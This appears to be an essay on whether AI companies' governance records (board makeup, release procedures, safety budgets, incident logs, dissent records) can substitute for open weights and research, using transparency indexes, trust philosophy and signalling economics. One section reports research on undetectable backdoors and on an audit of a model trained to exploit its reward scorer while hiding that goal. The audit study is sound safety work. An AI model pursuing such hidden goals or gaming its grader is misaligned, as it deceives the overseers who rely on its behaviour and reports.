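# Which governance disclosures can substitute for openness about AI models

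## What AI companies keep closed and what they could disclose instead

Governance disclosure means publishing how a company runs itself: who controls it, how it makes decisions, what it spends, what has gone wrong and who disagreed. It differs from model openness, which means publishing the company's AI models, the research behind them, or both.

Frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability, mostly keep those models closed. Anyone can pay to use the models, but outsiders cannot download them or read detailed accounts of how they were made. Since 2024, several people who follow these companies have proposed that the companies report on their own conduct. How much would such reports increase trust in a company that plans to keep its models closed?

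### Weights, data and methods

A trained AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts with more or less random numbers and adjusts them, using a huge amount of text or other data, until the model produces good outputs. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model, examine its inner workings, or train it further for purposes its maker never intended.

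If anyone may download the weights, the model is open-weight. A closed-weight model, by the definition in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, is one that people can reach only through interfaces its developer controls. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.)

Open research means publishing methods, data and results in enough detail for someone else to check or repeat the work. It is rarer than releasing weights, which a company can do without publishing any of this. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, asks for. Mozilla also describes a fuller release by a Swiss public consortium, which trained a model on public supercomputers and released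 the weights, data and training code.

Closed companies still publish a fair amount. They sell access to their models through a chat application or an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model and receive answers. The fast.ai essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) called this service "a small window into the full model". Its example was GPT-4, for which OpenAI gave the public a tightly controlled text conversation but no access to the model itself.

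Companies usually publish a system card with a major release, reporting what the model can do, where it falls short and how it performed on safety tests. Leading companies promised such reports in voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. The reports were to cover all significant new public releases and include tests for dangerous capabilities, so far as the company could responsibly disclose them, which leaves much to the company's judgement. In 2024, *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*, a running thread of notes, credited OpenAI with publishing the card for its GPT-4o model with the test results and the scorecard it had promised. It also noted a press report that OpenAI had rushed those tests. A company can publish the results it promised even if it rushed the tests, and a reader of the card could easily miss how many days the testers had, which is a fact about the company.

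Companies also choose which of their research papers to publish. One critic of Anthropic, writing when its large safety team had published about five papers that year, suspected that the team had much more unpublished research. Most frontier companies also publish a safety framework, which sets out their rules for assessing severe risks before they train or release a model. Outside academics score companies' openness about their models in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

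### How far the open models trail

At the start of December 2026, the leading publicly available model was a closed one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since the release of the first publicly available closed model that matched its score on a common index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Part of the lag is time that has passed since the open model's release. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

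The race had looked even closer six weeks earlier, when *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 53, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights but had announced a release date.

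The size of the gap depends a lot on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the research group's measurements, gives an average lag of four months across many abilities from January to May 2026. For cybersecurity alone, the figure was six to seven months in October. AISI measured four to seven months on its own cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. An older analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months where the test questions were public and eight to ten where they were private. This is likely in part because public questions leak into training data, which would make open models look better than they are on the tests people quote most.

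These comparisons cover only models that the public can use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real gap could be longer. A good open model is also not much help in checking a closed one. A researcher can study Kimi K3.1 Pro in detail and still know almost nothing about whether Anthropic tested Fable 5.2 properly.

### Why companies keep the weights

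The usual reasons for keeping a model closed are misuse, theft and competition. Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a one-person website that grades AI companies on safety, stated the first two clearly in *What AI companies should do* (October 2024). He argued that once models might have dangerous capabilities, a company should offer them through an API and keep the weights, because it can then monitor requests, block suspicious ones and identify the people who send them, which it can't do when a copy runs on someone else's machine.

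The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test that seems to bear this out. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a set of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve medicine or weapons, and the model refused none of them. That probably reflects Z.ai's training choices as much as the release of the weights, since a developer can train an open model to refuse. The better argument is that anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away, and nobody can recall the download. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* quotes AISI on "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". AISI also says that open weights let users keep their data at home, adapt the model, spend less, and rely on something that no provider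 can alter or switch off.

Theft matters because a thief who gets the weights has the whole model without paying to train it. Stein-Perlman expected weights to become some of the most strategically valuable assets ever, and wanted companies to be able to defend them against the best efforts of the most capable states, perhaps as early as 2027. This is a reason to guard the weights, but much less of a reason to keep quiet about security. AI Lab Watch suggested in the same post that companies publicly explain their security goals and release, for example, a redacted summary of what hired testers found when they tried to break in.

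Competition is a simpler reason to keep a model closed, since a company that sells access to it would rather not have other firms host it for less. Companies in a different commercial position may choose to release their weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Giving away the weights let others supply the computers and spread the model further than Moonshot could alone. The leading American developers keep their weights private. Krywko also quotes Dean Ball, who runs strategic futures at OpenAI, as warning that the result could be "full AI communism" if open-weight models came to dominate, which sounds more like a concern about ownership than about hacking.

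A company might withhold its model weights for safety or for profit, and outsiders can't tell which. Critics have stressed this problem. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* warned that restricting access would leave the most advanced AI to the staff of a few companies, who could then shape what people believe and censor whatever they chose.

Critics also make the narrower complaint that secrecy hides bad behaviour, and they have a documented case. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, describe May 2024 reports that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, even where the facts were public. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce them. The agreements seem unrelated to preventing misuse or theft. But open weights would not have revealed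 them, because a model's weights contain nothing about its maker's employment contracts.

### Five records of a company's conduct

An outsider needs a record of the company to learn that kind of fact. This report examines five such records. The example entries below all come from one imaginary company.

| Disclosure | What it contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Board composition | Who sits on the board, who chose them, who can remove them and what stake they hold in the company. | "Seven directors. Shareholders elect four and an independent trust elects three. The chair of the safety committee joined in March and owns no shares." |
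| Decision procedures | The steps the company must take before it trains or releases a model, and who can stop it. | "No release without the safety lead's signature. Only a board vote can override a refusal, and we publish the vote within 30 days." |
| Safety budget | The money, staff or computing power that goes to safety work. | "Second quarter: 140 of 1,900 technical staff and 6% of computing power. The plan was 8% of computing power." |
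| Incident log | Dated entries for cases in which a model or a safeguard failed, or nearly did. | "14 May. A faulty update switched off the filter on biology questions for 3 hours 20 minutes. Staff read 2,000 of the 41,000 conversations affected and found two of concern." |
| Dissent record | A note that someone with standing in a decision disagreed with it, and why. | "2 June. The head of testing opposed the 9 June release because the team had four days instead of ten. The chief executive went ahead; reasons attached." |

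Someone who downloaded this company's weights would learn none of these things. But a biologist with the weights could find out how much dangerous help the model gives when the filter is off, which nobody could learn from the log.

### Where the proposal came from

One early and fairly complete version of the idea that AI companies should report on their own governance appeared in the comments on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), the blog post that announced Stein-Perlman's website on 30 April. A reader suggested that he also grade companies on transparency, by asking whether they encouraged or discouraged whistleblowers, whether they reported bad news about safety as well as good, and whether they told the public enough to judge their safety culture and governance. Stein-Perlman asked what a company could publish to demonstrate the last of these, ideally something that a grader could assess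 without much personal judgement.

The reader claimed no well-formed thoughts on the matter but suggested several measures, which include rough versions of all five records above. Companies could survey their staff anonymously about safety and publish the results. Executives, employees and board members could blog regularly about governance, including their disagreements over important policies. Companies could reward whistleblowers and report periodically on their safety commitments, including how much computing power each safety team had received and used. They could also publicly promise to disclose negative safety news, so that employees could point to a broken commitment if a manager buried it. Finally, they could publish important governance documents, a suggestion that had seemed too basic to mention.

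Another commenter, who worked on the California AI safety bill SB 1047, was much less impressed with the site, saying it gave too much credit for voluntary commitments, which a company can easily break, and none for having a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. That objection also applies to most of the reader's list. Stein-Perlman partly answered it in a later post on commitments, arguing that a company that finds a good practice should announce it and, where relevant, show that it is following through. AI Lab Watch keeps a page that tracks such promises.

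Others were working on the same problem by the autumn. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in late September, a policy analyst and a former OpenAI governance researcher wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). AIWI, an outside group that supports whistleblowers in the industry, has since sponsored the staff survey, inviting employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI to answer anonymously. It plans to publish a report but will not compare or rank the companies, so readers may not learn much about any one of them.

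In another online exchange, one participant argued that a company which knows it is responsible gains little by proving it, and may reasonably decline the more burdensome kinds of transparency. A second replied that no existing company had earned that much trust, and that many useful disclosures would be little burden. A third thought the drawbacks were real: whistleblower channels can leak secrets, frank talk about risk brings bad press, and inspectors may later disagree with the company. The weakness of the first position is that outsiders cannot see what a company knows about itself, only what it publishes or what someone else reveals.

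A disclosure can substitute for openness if it supports a given claim about as strongly as open weights or open research would. For which claims, if any, do these five records meet that standard?

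## What open weights and open research let outsiders check

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, has since argued that people need evidence of trustworthiness, so that they can trust those who deserve it and refuse those who don't. She thinks more trust is the wrong aim, because people's attitude toward a person or institution can differ from the facts about whether it is trustworthy. A good fraudster, for example, gets plenty of trust. Her argument applies to people who want AI companies to be more open, who often say that openness builds trust.

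O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives the example of Bernard Madoff. Supposedly shrewd professionals entrusted billions to him, and a poll of his clients would presumably have found very high levels of trust. O'Neill wants people to judge narrower things, such as whether a particular claim is true or a particular promise is reliable. This is harder than running a poll, because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) lists honesty, competence and reliability as the qualities to look for.

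Publishing information doesn't automatically help. The 2017 note describes transparency as only a matter of "putting content in the public domain", where people with less time or knowledge often can't find it, understand it or check it. In *Trust and Transparency*, the fourth Reith lecture, O'Neill argued that transparency can even add to the ways of deceiving the public. The 2009 lecture called it striking that trust had fallen over the same decades in which accountability grew stricter. Trust may have fallen less than that suggests, since the 2017 note says that the polls have changed little. *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication* does call transparency "an effective antidote to secrecy", which is the benefit that matters for something like OpenAI's exit agreements.

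Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but almost nobody could learn anything by looking at the file. Most people will rely on experts whether or not a model's weights are open. With open weights, experts can study the model and publish what they find without working for the company or asking its permission, and other experts can check the results and disagree in public.

### What people can do with the weights

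Open weights let researchers study how a model behaves and what happens inside it. They can do some of this through an API, but the company can filter the answers or replace the model with a slightly different one. With the weights, a biologist can find out whether the company removed dangerous knowledge from the model or only trained it to refuse questions about that knowledge. The biologist couldn't learn this from an incident log, which would list only the failed refusals that the company's staff noticed.

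To repeat a company's own safety tests, outsiders need the test questions and the code that ran them, which are part of open research, as well as the weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers what thirteen companies had published about their main models. Twelve had reported tests of what the model could do, but only IBM and AI21 Labs had released the code and prompts for those tests. Only IBM had done so for tests of risk. None had said how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a good score came from memory.

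Anyone with the weights can write new tests, which may be a better check than repeating the company's own. A governance record would help less, because it could show that the company's rules required a test, or that the head of testing wanted another week, but not whether someone else running the test would get the same result. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access much like an employee's, could find that out without any public release.

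A downloaded model also keeps working whatever its maker does later. The 2024 edition of the index assessed an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the 2025 edition assessed a closed one. Anyone who had downloaded the earlier model could keep using it. A closed company could promise in writing to keep a model available for ten years, which customers might reasonably value, but they would have nothing to run if a later board broke the promise or the company went bankrupt.

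Open weights also spread power, as the fast.ai essay argued for. How far they spread it is debatable, because the largest models need hardware that few people own, and a company that releases one model still decides alone what the next one will be like. But users can change an open model without asking anybody. A published list of directors might show that seven people share control of a company instead of one, but it would not give outsiders any control.

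A company can't give people continued use of a model, or disperse power over it, by describing itself, however honestly. Governance records can therefore replace openness, if at all, only as evidence that outsiders use to answer questions.

### What the weights leave out

Outsiders can't answer some of the most important questions about a company by examining its models' weights. For example, two companies might release equally safe models. At the first, the safety lead could have stopped the release but saw no reason to. At the second, the safety lead objected, but the chief executive released the model anyway, and it happened to be safe. Outsiders who tested both models would find no difference, but they would have good reason to worry more about the second company's next release.

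Open weights also reveal nothing about a model that the company has not released yet. Google says it may test a model internally, then give it to trusted testers, then to a small share of users, and only later to everyone. During the early stages, the model could leak or misbehave while the public has no weights to examine. A company that publishes weights can also keep a stronger model for its own use. Outsiders need the company or someone inside it to tell them what it runs internally, for how long and with what precautions.

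Research papers seldom show whether a company listens to warnings, because they rarely include internal objections that an experiment was unsafe. The company may not publish its formal rules either. Seven of the thirteen companies in the index published risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which they would hold a model back or test it further. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, did not. Outsiders could measure how dangerous those companies' models were, but could not learn how dangerous a model would have to be before either company held it back.

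### The substitution argument

All this makes it tempting to treat governance records as another route to the same place. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Outsiders need grounds for trusting a company that makes powerful AI.
2. Model openness is one source of such grounds.
3. Records of how the company runs itself are another source.
4. The two sources bear on the same claims.

So a company that publishes good enough records can keep its models closed and leave outsiders no worse placed to judge it.

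O'Neill would presumably amend premise 1, since outsiders need reasons to refuse trust as much as to give it. Premise 2 is true within limits. Premise 3 depends on whether outsiders can believe what a company reports about itself, which depends on whether a dishonest company would find it hard to produce the same report. It also depends on who can read the records. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that companies increasingly disclose information privately under voluntary commitments and recent laws. It argues that private disclosure alone cannot produce the trust and accountability that public disclosure can. Customers would learn only that a confidential filing exists, though a regulator might learn a lot from it.

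Premise 4 is the weak one, because it holds for some claims and fails for others. Take three things that a company might say about a new model:

- **"It can't help a novice make a dangerous virus."** Biologists with the weights could test this directly. The names of the directors and the size of the safety budget have almost no bearing on it.
- **"We would have delayed the release if the tests had gone badly."** The weights have no bearing on this at all. A published procedure would help, and a record of past delays would help a good deal more.
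- **"We tested it thoroughly."** Here both kinds of evidence count. Outsiders with the weights could look for obvious dangers that the company had missed. A record of who did the testing, how long they had and who objected would also help to show whether the work was thorough.

Only the last claim is a good candidate for substitution, and even there the two kinds of evidence would catch different failures, because how carefully a test was done doesn't determine whether it missed something important.

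A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that most people who board an aircraft have never inspected one. They rely on what they know about airlines, manufacturers and regulators, and O'Neill agrees that people in complex societies need indirect ways of judging honesty and competence. If a company pays skilled testers, lets them block releases and publishes their objections, its statement about the virus becomes more believable. The governance records would be evidence about the company's honesty and competence, and so indirect evidence about the model.

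Good records may justify believing that a company is reporting what it found, which is probably the best case for governance disclosure. But they don't show whether the company found everything that matters, because even an honest and careful company can be wrong about its model. If nobody on the staff thought to test for a problem, it won't appear in the company's logs or minutes. With open weights, outsiders who have different ideas about where to look can run their own tests.

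### How open developers score on disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best available test of whether companies that release their weights are also open about everything else. Wan and colleagues scored each company's flagship model as of May 2025 against 100 indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four indicators covered what went into the model, such as data, computing power and cost. Thirty covered the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 covered what happened once people were using it.

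The team contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports on themselves. It then wrote reports on six others that seemed too important to leave out, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest their results or supply more information, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that fall may reflect a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and the team had made others stricter. The mix of companies had also changed, but that can't be the whole explanation, because scores fell for seven of the nine companies included in both years.

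The five open-weight developers averaged 50 and the eight closed ones averaged 35. IBM (95) and AI21 Labs (66) account for that entire lead. The other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, which is below the closed companies' average. Writer, a closed company that sells to businesses, scored 72. Without IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, the open and closed groups both average about 30.

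Thirteen companies are too few for firm conclusions, but the kind of customer a company has seems to matter to its score at least as much as whether it releases weights. The three top scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, and so asks more questions than an ordinary chatbot user would.

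The totals also combine very different kinds of disclosure. The table shows how many points seven of the companies earned in total and on three topics.

| Company | Weights | Total (of 100) | Basic facts about the model (of 4) | Risks (of 5) | Monitoring after release (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 66 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 46 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
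| Google | Closed | 41 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta | Open | 31 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, concludes that openness "isn't sufficient for" transparency. DeepSeek and Meta disclosed a fair amount about what their models were but little about risks, while OpenAI did the reverse. DeepSeek earned no points for monitoring after release, which includes whether a company reports cases of misuse and whether it promises not to sue researchers who test its model in good faith. Meta, whose total score had been 60 the year before, published no technical report for Llama 4, the open-weight model that the team assessed. IBM's example shows that a company can be both open and transparent.

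Among the closed companies, Anthropic responded to 27 of the 100 indicators with the same sentence, which said that the information was proprietary and that the company was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons for some of its refusals, for example that details of its computing power might help rivals or attackers work out how it had built the model. Yet both companies described how they protect their weights from theft, even though secrecy would be easier to defend on that subject.

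The index measures how much a company discloses, so a high score doesn't show that the company behaves well. A company could earn the point for risk thresholds by publishing reckless ones. The index also has fairly few indicators on governance. Only three come under accountability: whether someone reviews the model before release, whether the company has a policy to protect whistleblowers, and what it has promised governments. A few others are closely related, such as how the company divides computing power among its teams. A company could publish all five of the records in the previous section and still get a mediocre score.

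### DeepSeek and the American government

Releasing its weights did not win DeepSeek the American government's trust either. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order, dated 24 July, requiring federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems and stop buying them. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order also covers other firms' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", though agencies can request exceptions. Several federal bodies, including the Navy and the Department of Commerce, and states including New York, Tennessee and Virginia had already imposed their own bans.

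Reuters' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026) gives the department's reasons. One was that using DeepSeek might send sensitive data to China. This risk is serious for an online service operated from China but much smaller for downloaded weights, which an agency can run on its own machines without an internet connection. Another reason was that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Open weights should help with this concern because anyone can search them for such problems, and specialists had been free to do so for well over a year. The department still described the problems only as possible when it banned the products.

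The ban supports only limited conclusions, because the same administration has also restricted Chinese drones, internet routers and electronics testing laboratories, and might have excluded a Chinese AI company whatever it published. Under O'Neill's distinction between trust and trustworthiness, the ban shows only that the department did not trust DeepSeek.

The DeepSeek case shows that open weights may not address a particular government's fears. Much of the concern was about what China might gain from DeepSeek's position, which outsiders can't learn from the weights. Governance disclosure would probably have done little better. Even if DeepSeek published its board members, its release procedures and every internal objection, American officials would still wonder what the Chinese government might ask of the company in private.

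### Flaws that inspection can miss

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant some kinds of flaw that nobody could feasibly find by inspecting it, even with all the weights. An inspection that finds no flaws is therefore evidence that a model is sound, but not proof.

Most inspections are limited first by what the inspectors are allowed to see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests and read the answers. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal workings, so the auditor can mount stronger attacks, try to explain a behaviour, or retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers material such as the training data, the code, the documentation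 and the results of the company's own tests. Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, and that companies could grant the rest securely without publishing their weights.

An experiment at Anthropic later gave this argument some support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers during training. They asked four teams to look for anything worrying, without telling them what was there. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team could only use the model through an API and did not find it.

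This result comes from one model and one API-only team, so it is suggestive at best. It also doesn't show that releasing the weights is enough, because the three successful teams had the training data as well, which most open-weight developers don't publish. Someone who downloads DeepSeek's model has less to work with than those teams did, while an auditor with internal access at a closed company could have more.

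## When a company's account of itself counts as evidence

Most outsiders have to judge a closed company by what it publishes about itself, because few will get an auditor's access. A company with something to hide can publish reassuring things too, so the value of a disclosure depends mostly on how easily an untrustworthy company could have made the same one.

### The arithmetic of a reassuring statement

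Suppose a company has a stop rule, which commits it to halt a model's training or release if tests reveal certain dangers. Outsiders want to know whether the company would follow the rule if that meant losing a lot of money. They have no idea, so they start by assuming a 50% chance that it would.

In an invented example, 100 of 200 companies in this position are reliable and would honour the rule, and the other 100 would not. Each can publish a statement that its leaders stand behind the rule. Ninety of the reliable companies do so, as do 80 of the unreliable ones, since they lose nothing by it. Of the 170 companies that publish the statement, 90 are reliable, so reading it raises the probability that a company will honour the rule only from 0.50 to 90/170, or about 0.53.

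Suppose the company instead publishes dated records of two releases delayed under the rule, with the test results and the names of the people who ordered the delays. Ninety of the reliable companies could still do this, but only 20 of the unreliable ones. The probability that the company is reliable rises to 90/110, or 0.82.

Both figures come from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In terms of odds, it reads:

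odds after = odds before × (share of reliable companies that would make the disclosure ÷ share of unreliable companies that would)

The ratio in brackets is 1.125 for the statement and 4.5 for the records. Adding more weak disclosures doesn't help much. Five independent statements with a ratio of 1.125 each would raise the probability only to 0.64, and five posts from the same press office are far from independent.

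In the same example, a company's silence is also evidence. If the statement is easy to make, 10 reliable and 20 unreliable companies stay silent, so a silent company has a one in three chance of being reliable. If the disclosure is hard to fake, 10 reliable and 80 unreliable companies stay silent, and the chance falls to one in nine.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. Whether the listener can learn from it depends on how closely their interests match. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. If their interests are the same, the speaker can tell the whole truth and the listener can believe it. If one's gain is always the other's loss, the listener learns nothing useful from the message.

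In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender and a receiver whose interests only partly align. The sender knows something the receiver doesn't and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that, once each side has adjusted to the other, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

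A simple numerical example shows why. Suppose an AI model's true risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the company wants the public's estimate to be 10 points too low. Both sides' losses grow with the square of the error, so they dislike large errors much more than small ones. Exact figures can't be credible, because if the public believed them, the company would understate each one by 10 points. But the company can credibly report "low" for anything under 70 and "high" for anything over it. The public responds to "low" with an estimate of 35, the middle of that range, and to "high" with 85. A company whose true figure is 70 wants an estimate of 60, which is 25 points from either, so it doesn't care which it reports. A company does better reporting "low" if its figure is below 70 and "high" if it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

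If the company wanted an estimate only 2 points too low, it could credibly distinguish up to five ranges, but if it wanted one 25 points too low, the public could learn nothing from what it said. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

AI companies share some interests with the public, since a catastrophe would hurt them too, but they also want to sell their products. A company's warning that its new model is much riskier than the last one may therefore count as evidence even if nobody can check it, while its assurance that a risk is "very low" rather than "low" probably doesn't.

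### Costly signals

A company that wants people to believe more than this has to do something that an unreliable company would find harder. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains this with employers who can't tell good workers from bad ones before hiring them. One group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Education costs the less productive group 1 per unit and the more productive group half that. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else.

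If the bar is 1.5 units, a less productive worker who clears it earns 2 and spends 1.5. That leaves 0.5, so this worker is better off skipping school and taking the wage of 1. A more productive worker spends only 0.75 and is left with 1.25, so this worker is better off going to school. The employer's guess is right every time, even though education in this model teaches nobody anything. Any bar between 1 and 2 would give the same result.

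If education were equally difficult for more and less productive workers, both groups would make the same choice and an employer couldn't use it to tell them apart. Similarly, an expensive safety conference is not evidence that a company is careful, because a rich but careless company can afford one too. Ten years of published test records are better evidence, because a careful company already has them and a careless one would have to invent them.

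*Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) contrasts net-zero pledges, which any firm can publish, with changes to a firm's plant, noting that no firm can "decommission a coal boiler through its communications team". For an AI company, the closest equivalent to decommissioning a boiler may be not selling a model it has finished.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to AI in CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023). CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University, and Toner was also on OpenAI's board at the time. The report defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price, in money, reputation or politics, if it fails to follow through. It describes four kinds:

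- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start, for example by building a large testing facility.
- **Instalment costs** fall due later, as when a developer agrees to continuing verification of its systems.
- **Reducible costs** are paid up front but can be earned back, such as investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

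One of the report's three case studies covered companies that release language models. Its best-known example was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET classed the delay as an instalment cost and credited Anthropic with showing that it would avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's launch seemed to have set off.

The delay probably cost Anthropic customers, but it is weaker evidence by Spence's standard, because a company whose product wasn't quite ready could also have waited and claimed the credit, and outsiders couldn't have told the difference. The restraint also didn't last, according to a critic in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. The critic argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release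 only "second-best" models, but that it then released Claude 3 Opus and later models, which it described as being at the frontier. Giving up sales in one year is some evidence about the people who did it, but it doesn't commit them to doing so again.

Public promises have the same problem. In early 2026, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose catastrophic risk (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). Under the revised policy, it promises to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The change brought Anthropic some bad press, and a promise only weakly constrains a company that expects nothing worse for changing it.

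### Why silence should be bad news

If false statements are impossible, or at least easy to catch, a company can only choose how much of the truth to publish. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that the company will publish all of it. His example is a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100 each. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can't lie about it, but may say nothing or be vague.

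Suppose a seller says a box holds at least six apples. Buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that the box is empty if the seller says nothing. A seller who expects buyers to think this way does best to state the true number.

With incident logs, the company with the cleanest record would publish first, to stand out from the rest. The next cleanest would then have to publish or be lumped in with worse companies, and so on, until only the very worst had any reason to keep quiet. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result in a model of a salesman and a buyer, and described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

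The argument is neat, but AI companies plainly haven't unravelled, as their low scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index show. The argument needs several assumptions, and most of them are doubtful here:

- **Outsiders know that the company has the information.** A company that never ran a test has no result to hide, and from outside it looks the same as one that ran the test and buried the result.
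- **Outsiders can catch lies and omissions.** Milgrom points out that in his model the buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
- **Disclosure is free.** Publishing security details may help thieves, and publishing methods may help rivals.
- **Readers can absorb everything.** Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, up to the buyer's limit.
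- **Readers draw the sceptical conclusion, and the company suffers for it.** If customers don't care about incident logs, an empty box sells as well as a full one.

A company's silence is especially hard to interpret when disclosure could really harm it, because dishonest companies can use that harm as an excuse. Anthropic told the index 27 times that information was proprietary, and a strict follower of Grossman would have assumed the worst each time. Some of those answers probably protected genuine trade secrets, but readers couldn't tell which.

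Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people are as sceptical as the theory requires. In their laboratory game, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guessed the number, earning more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. If both sides reasoned like Grossman's buyers and sellers, every sender with a 2 or more would report it, and receivers would guess 1 when the sender stayed silent.

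Senders reported high numbers but withheld low ones. They withheld more when they expected to gain more from the receiver's guess, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld numbers unless they got repeated feedback. If senders hide every 1 and every 2, for example, the hidden numbers average 1.5. A receiver who guesses 2.5 is then one point too high on average, and senders with either number were right to hide it.

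A game with five numbers is much simpler than judging an AI company, so the public probably does worse than these receivers did. Regulators and specialist journalists may do better because they assess the same companies repeatedly. But even they get feedback only when something hidden becomes public, as OpenAI's exit agreements did, and nobody knows how much stays hidden.

### What legal liability adds

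Crawford and Sobel assumed that lying carried no penalty, while Grossman and Milgrom assumed that it was impossible. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as the two ends of a range, with most real communication between them. The law can change where a statement falls in that range.

A prospectus is the document a company gives investors when it offers shares to the public. In the United States, buyers can sue over a false statement in it if a reasonable investor would consider the matter important, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks that handled the sale may also have to pay, unless they can show that they investigated properly. This gives them a financial reason to check the draft.

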